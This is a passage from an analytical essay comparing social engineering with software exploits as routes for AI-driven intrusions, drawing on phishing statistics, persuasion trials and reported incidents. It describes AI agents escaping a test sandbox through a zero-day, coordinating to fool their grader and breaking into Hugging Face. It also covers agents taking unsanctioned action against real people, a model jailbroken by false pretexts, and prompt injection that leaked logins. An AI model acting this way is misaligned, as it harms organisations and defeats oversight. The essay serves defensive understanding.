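Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, however, because everyone who receives the same email reads the same story, and he cannot be sure beforehand that it is a good one. If half of his stories have a click rate of 2% and half have 18%, the average is still 10%, but if he picks one story at random and sends it to 29 people, his chance of at least one click is 72%, not 95%. An AI that invents a different story for each recipient avoids this problem, which may help the attacker more than the higher average click rate does.

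### When one report stops the campaign

A recipient may report a phishing email, and the security team can then delete the other copies, block the link and warn everyone else. Suppose recipients read the email one at a time. Each clicks with probability *p*, reports with probability *r*, or does neither, and the first report ends the campaign.

The attacker wins if the first person who does anything clicks. That can happen with the first recipient (probability *p*), or with the second after the first has done nothing, and so on:

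*p* + (1 − *p* − *r*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *r*)²*p* + … = *p* / (*p* + *r*)

Sending more emails no longer improves the attacker's chance of winning, because each additional recipient may report the email as well as fall for it. Personalisation still helps a great deal. At the 9.6% reporting rate in Rozema and Davis's trial, generic emails with a 3.9% success rate would win 29% of the time, AI-personalised emails with a 10% rate would win 51% of the time, and human-personalised emails with a 24.2% rate would win 72% of the time.

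Rozema and Davis also recorded whether anyone reported the phishing email before the first click. In their trial 10.4% of employees clicked, so the formula predicts that a report comes first in 48% of campaigns. The actual figure was between 36% and 55%, depending on what training the employees had received. The prediction is about right, although there were only 33 campaigns.

The model assumes that the security team reacts instantly, which favours the defender. In the same trial, half of the reports took longer than 21 minutes. An attacker who sends all the emails at once can collect clicks in the meantime. Early reports from employees helped Cloudflare but did not prevent the breach at Twitter.

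Lain and colleagues found that after their partner company added a reporting button to its email program, about 10% of reports of phishing emails came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if attackers targeted 100 of a company's 1,000 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the email, one of them very probably within five minutes. At the 10% rate, the chance of at least one report within five minutes is 93% if 25 employees report the email (1 − 0.9²⁵), but only 57% if 8 do.

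The employees did not tire of reporting during the 15 months. Their reports were accurate 68% of the time, and an automatic check filtered out most of the inaccurate ones, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day by hand.

### Shared warnings and growing suspicion

Reporting a phishing email protects other people only if the security team can recognise the similar emails sent to them. In the last five months of Lain and colleagues' study, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked the reports to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

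That method works poorly when an AI writes each email separately. But the emails still need senders and links. Czybik and colleagues reused a small set of invented senders, and they note that a filter could have caught the emails by the senders' names. An attacker can register more web addresses and invent more people, but this costs money and leaves more to keep track of.

Personalisation may also reduce the number of reports. In Francia and colleagues' survey, as emails became more personal, people who did not intend to click were less likely to say they would report them and more likely to say they would delete them. If real employees behave the same way, *p* rises and *r* falls, both of which help the attacker.

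An attacker whose campaign fails can also try again. If each campaign has a 51% chance of success and employees don't become more careful after earlier ones, at least one of three campaigns will succeed 88% of the time. Suppose instead that the first report leads to a warning that halves the click rate to 5% and doubles the reporting rate to 19.2%. The second and third campaigns would then have a 21% chance each, and the chance of at least one success would fall to 69%. The size of this effect is hypothetical, but ViKing's success rate fell by more than half when people heard that their company had been attacked.

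Such suspicion may not last, and it seems to be specific to the story an email tells. In San Diego, employees who had avoided several months of phishing emails still clicked on later ones. In Braunschweig, 4.1% clicked on the fake password notice, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% for similar notices in 2024, so the staff may have learned to recognise that type of email. Recognising one type would help them little against an attacker who can have a new story written for three cents.

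### When two people have to be deceived

If an action needs approval from two particular people, and each independently falls for the deception with probability *p*, the chance that both do is *p*². Even at the human author's rate of 24.2%, that is only about 6%.

The two people who approve a change must be fixed in advance. If any two employees will do, an attacker who emails 29 people at a 10% click rate has an 80% chance of getting at least two clicks. A rule that lets any two of several hundred support staff approve a change is therefore much weaker than one that names the second person.

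The two people must also judge separately. If an attacker has a 24.2% chance of fooling each person, the chance of fooling both is about 6% when their judgments are independent. It doubles to 12% if the second person approves half of the attacker's requests that the first has approved. Bybit was an extreme case because its staff all relied on the same falsified page.

### What the filters stop

None of the university and hospital experiments measured how many phishing emails would normally reach an inbox, because the organisations deliberately let the test emails through. Where filters did check the test emails, the results varied widely. When Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 of their emails against the university's filter, it flagged one. In San Diego, a configuration error twice exposed a group's test emails to Microsoft's filter, which quarantined nearly all of them.

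The difference may lie in how the emails were made. San Diego's messages used a commercial training company's templates and went to thousands of people, so they contained repeated text that a filter could detect. The Braunschweig emails were nearly all different and read like ordinary academic correspondence. The Texas university's filters missed about 5% of known phishing attempts, but the university could count only the attempts that somebody eventually noticed.

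A filter that stops 95% of emails would reduce a 10% click rate to 0.5% per email sent. The attacker would then need to send 598 emails for a 95% chance of at least one click, which would cost about $18, too little to deter him. The greater risk to him is that the blocked emails, about 568 of them, could alert the security team.

AI can also help defenders. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their study, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At the Texas university, which delivered about 335,000 emails a day, even a 1% rate would have produced more than 3,000 false alarms daily.

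### Clicks that lead nowhere

Most of these experiments count a click on a link as a success, but a click alone usually gives the attacker nothing. In Texas, 1,052 people clicked and 463 of them (44%) went on to enter data on the page. The study did not check whether the passwords were real.

If 10% of recipients click and 44% of those enter a working password, the attacker gets a password from 4.4% of recipients. He must then email 67 people for a 95% chance of getting at least one password, compared with 29 for at least one click. If only one in ten of those passwords gets him past the second factor, he must email about 680 people for the same chance of getting in. A large company has that many employees, so protection that usually works can still fail against a campaign sent to everyone. But a campaign that size also gives hundreds of people a chance to report it, and with a 9.6% reporting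 rate he would have about a 4% chance of getting in before the first report.

At a company that requires hardware keys for every login, as Cloudflare did, it makes no difference how many passwords he collects.

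## What the record predicts for a persuasive AI attacker

To predict from past break-ins what an AI attacker would do is to rely on a base rate, which is how often something happened in past cases of a given kind. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human attackers often get into computer systems through people.
2. They do so because deception is cheap and works.
3. An AI would be at least as persuasive as they are.
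4. Its advantage in breaking software would not be larger still.
5. So an AI attacker would also go through people.

The first premise supports less than it seems to, because the forecast depends on which past cases the AI's target resembles. In Verizon's 2026 data, attackers are known to have begun by deceiving someone in 22% of cases and by exploiting a software flaw in 31%, so on that data alone a software flaw is the better prediction. In Mandiant's cloud investigations, attackers began with deception in 38% of cases and with a software flaw in 6%.

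Deception's future share also depends on how much AI helps with each route. As an invented example, suppose AI lets attackers succeed ten times as often by deceiving people and 50 times as often by exploiting software. Every 22 deceptions and 31 exploits today would become 220 and 1,550, and deception's share of the two would fall from 42% to 12%. If the multipliers were swapped, it would rise to 78%. Past shares are therefore a good guide only if AI helps both routes about equally.

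### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the third premise its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists social manipulation among the abilities that could make an advanced AI powerful, because a confined AI might use it to talk its guards into releasing it. He also lists hacking, which might let the same AI escape through a security hole. His list supports the claim that an AI could escape by manipulating people, but it doesn't show which route an AI would prefer.

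Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to show by experiment that confining an AI would fail. In 2002 he began playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who were sure they would not release it. The first two released it. He later reported playing three more games for money and winning one. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The volunteers knew they were playing a game, and Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what persuaded the three who released it.

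In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski doubted that intelligence gives this kind of power over others, using the example of Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and complained that participants in most experiments lose little or nothing by complying.

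### Trials against expert persuaders

Trials in 2026 settled part of this dispute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The most persuasive humans could win up to £1,000. One of the human groups was made up of debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters also chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

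| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after practising against it and studying what it would have written in their place.

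The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Voice phishing imposes a similar limit, because an AI caller cannot speak much faster than a person without sounding strange. The trial suggests that such a caller would be about as persuasive as a very good human one, which is enough for the third premise.

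Participants were almost unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Both results would also help an impostor. The persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but an intruder needs it only until the employee resets a password.

Persuasion also requires a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation about the policy moved another group's by 0.36. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics,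 40% of the first group never encountered the argument.

Hidden political persuasion was very weak because people could ignore it, and most employees could likewise ignore a talkative stranger. But a help desk has to answer, and the caller decides what the conversation is about, so that obstacle hardly exists there.

### From an opinion to a password

A shift of a few points on an opinion scale is very different from obtaining a password, which an employee either gives away or does not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. For a signature to count, participants had to enter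 their names and email addresses on a separate website.

Across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the correlation between changing minds and collecting signatures was 0.05, practically zero. Supplying information was the most effective approach for changing opinions but the least effective for collecting signatures. The large trials of opinion change may therefore be a poor guide to which AI would be best at getting an employee to do something.

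The effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI only had to get them to act. A help desk agent is in a similar position because he already wants to help employees who have lost their phones. The caller only has to convince him that he is speaking to one.

Other trials also found effects on behaviour. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of participants chose a sponsored book in the most persuasive condition and 22% did in the least persuasive. Random choice among the five books would have given 20%.

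These acts require little sacrifice, and no employer forbids them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still stands for acts that require more. The objection is weaker against social engineering, because an employee who approves a false login is acting against his own interests but thinks he is doing his job. The attacker has to hide the harm, which is easier than persuading somebody to accept it.

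The trial closest to an actual deception, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), had only 22 participants. In this study of romance scams, participants texted with two partners for a week without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's.

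That is ten people against four. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one with puzzles, so some participants may have found the AI's app more useful. The human partners had six hours of training, far less than a professional scammer. The result makes it plausible that an AI can use a week of friendly conversation to get someone to install a program, which is what the attackers needed from the axios maintainer, but it is weak evidence that AI does this better than criminals do.

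None of these people was an employee with a job to lose and a rule to follow. In the ViKing experiment, an automated caller tried to persuade people who had such a rule, though only in a role play, and it did much worse against those who had been warned. But many real attackers have had to do little persuading. If Clorox's complaint is accurate, its help desk reset a caller's login without asking any difficult questions, and an AI could have made that call years ago.

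### What AI does to the cost of exploits

The fourth premise looked safe at the beginning of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, could find software flaws but almost never turned them into working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Its successor, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times in the same test.

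Mythos Preview also found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

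A thousand runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or roughly $500 each. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine but not enter it. A way into a system costs far more than a finding, and brokers have offered up to $200,000 for a single firewall exploit.

Breaking into a company's network takes more than one exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, and AISI reports that it also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts. Real companies have staff who may notice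 an intruder, so success rates against a well-run company would probably be lower.

AI is a few points more persuasive than the best humans in text and perhaps no more persuasive in speech, while one model beat its predecessor about ninetyfold at writing exploits. The first comparison is with people and the second is with an older model, and persuasion had less room to improve because human callers were already good at it. Still, the fourth premise is now the weakest of the four.

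Attackers' own use of AI points weakly in the same direction. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 69% had used its models to develop tools such as malware. From the first half of the year to the second, use for phishing fell by 8.6%, while use for searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. But the sample includes only users whom one company caught, and requests for phishing emails could fall without phishing itself falling, because criminals can reuse a good email.

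### How AI-run intrusions got in

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state group was using Claude to break into organisations. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for software flaws, wrote exploits for them and collected logins once inside, while its operators spent a few minutes approving each stage. It also sometimes reported logins that did not work, which slowed the operators down.

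The attackers directed their social engineering at the model, Claude. They used ordinary pretexting, telling it that they worked for security companies and that it was helping to test defences.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is closer to the case Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind, because no human had ordered it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software, in an environment with no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through a zero-day in a program that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' logins that somebody had left exposed online, and used these along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in.

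Two members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had made and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to learn how to fool the program that graded them.

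The agents entered through software and exposed logins, but they had little choice. Their task was to exploit software, and they started with no telephone and no people to talk to. Some did pressure other agents, acting as recruiters who urged those with little time left to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest.

A second incident that month makes it unsafe to generalise from the one at Hugging Face. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and later said that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. Such attacks can depend on a maintainer's trust, as the one on XZ Utils did, or on software alone.

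When humans direct the AI, the routes are mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

| Attackers | Targets | Main way in |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Phishing |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Many companies and their customers | Stolen or exposed logins, with some phishing by email and phone |
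| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Software flaws and weak or stolen logins |
| French-speaking political activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Software flaws |

The Russian group had AI agents choose web addresses, send the phishing emails and watch for victims. The Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search security products for new flaws around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Each group seems to have automated the kind of attack it already wanted to make. Anthropic selected these cases because they were unusual, so counting them would not give a base rate.

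### Which route an AI would try first

Human attackers choose between routes by what they expect to gain, and AI changes the cost of each route. If a call and an exploit both cost almost nothing, the cheaper one has little advantage, and the chance of success matters more. An attacker can also try both. If a call works 20% of the time and an exploit 80%, and the two are independent, trying both works 84% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.2).

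At the end of 2026, an AI trying to break into any one of many ordinary companies would probably start with software flaws and exposed logins. It can test thousands of systems without needing a person to respond, and many organisations are slow to patch. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for logins that developers had left inside, which required neither a new exploit nor a conversation with anyone.

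The order could well be reversed for a company that keeps its data with a large cloud provider and patches promptly. A change in prices could also reverse it. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use it to remove flaws before they release a program. They expect a difficult transition first, and at the time of writing more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched.

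Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers first so that they could start fixing vulnerabilities. That head start may be short. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. A few months is long enough only for organisations that patch promptly.

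Any prediction about the first route could therefore be out of date within a year.

### Whether people remain a way in

A second prediction, which depends much less on prices, is that attackers will still be able to get in through people even if better software closes the technical routes. Even a flawless program carries out the commands of its authorised users, so an attacker can get in by persuading an authorised employee to reset a password, approve a transfer or publish a new version.

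The cases support this fairly well. The GRU used John Podesta's password to take his emails from Google's servers. North Korean hackers got Bybit's staff to approve the theft. If the Dutch reporting is right, a recruited engineer helped get Stuxnet into a plant with no internet connection. In each case the attackers used somebody's legitimate access, which patching the target's own servers would not have removed.

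An owner can make social engineering harder by limiting what any one employee can give away, as Cloudflare did with hardware keys. Figures from companies are a poor guide to how often it would work against isolated and classified networks.

The prediction also does not require an unusually persuasive AI, since teenagers got into Twitter's systems through social engineering. A much more persuasive AI would matter most where staff are well trained but the checks still depend on their judgement.

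### How an AI differs from a human caller

An AI attacker would probably differ most from a human one in the number of conversations it could hold. A human caller has to pick valuable targets because each call takes time, while an AI could call every employee of every company on a list. It could also keep calling any help desk that does not record failed attempts.

A large volume of activity is easier to notice, however. OpenAI's agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July 2026, and the staff who investigated found that somebody had taken it over. The Chinese state group's sustained activity also eventually led to its detection. But a warning helps only if staff understand it. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the agents' scanning on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

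An AI can also imitate a particular person's voice. Listeners tested by Bhatti and colleagues could not pick out synthetic voices, but they had heard no request that might have made them suspicious. A cloned voice fools an agent who relies on recognising a colleague's voice, but not one who calls the colleague back.

Patience takes an AI little effort, but it does not come automatically. The AI system in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* needed a memory for earlier days, delays before replies, small typing errors and a module that restarted the conversation after a silence. The paper also reports interviews with people from inside scam compounds, where about 87% of the workers did the repetitive work of finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 said they used AI every day. But forced labour was still cheaper than full automation, and the gangs left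 the final step, getting the money, to their most experienced people.

Jia Tan's two-year deception of the XZ Utils project would suit an AI better than most deceptions because it took place entirely in writing and much of the work was routine. One system could also run the same deception on hundreds of projects at once. Each additional project would give another maintainer the chance to notice a pattern, though an AI could vary its style more easily than a person can.

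An AI has no body, so it would have to hire or deceive someone to collect a new login in person, as Transport for London required of its staff, or to carry a drive into an isolated network. The threat of prison doesn't deter the AI itself, though it might deter its operator. A company that runs the model can also cut off the operator's account, as Anthropic did in all these cases, but nobody can do this if the model runs on the attacker's own computers.

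Defenders also use AI, with uneven results. It can be good at recognising phishing emails, but according to *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations tested. A friendly chat contains nothing suspicious until the request at the end. A filter that processes only text also cannot verify that a caller is the employee he claims to be.

Attackers could also trick an AI that answers help desk calls, though companies may want one because it never gets tired or embarrassed about refusing. The Chinese state group got past Claude's training with a false job description. In another case in Anthropic's 2026 report, a criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated test system, which then disclosed the logins it held. He tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days.

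An attacker can also practice on a copy of a widely sold model until he finds a story that works, then use that story on every company that bought the model. Human agents differ from one another, so a story that fools one may not fool the next.
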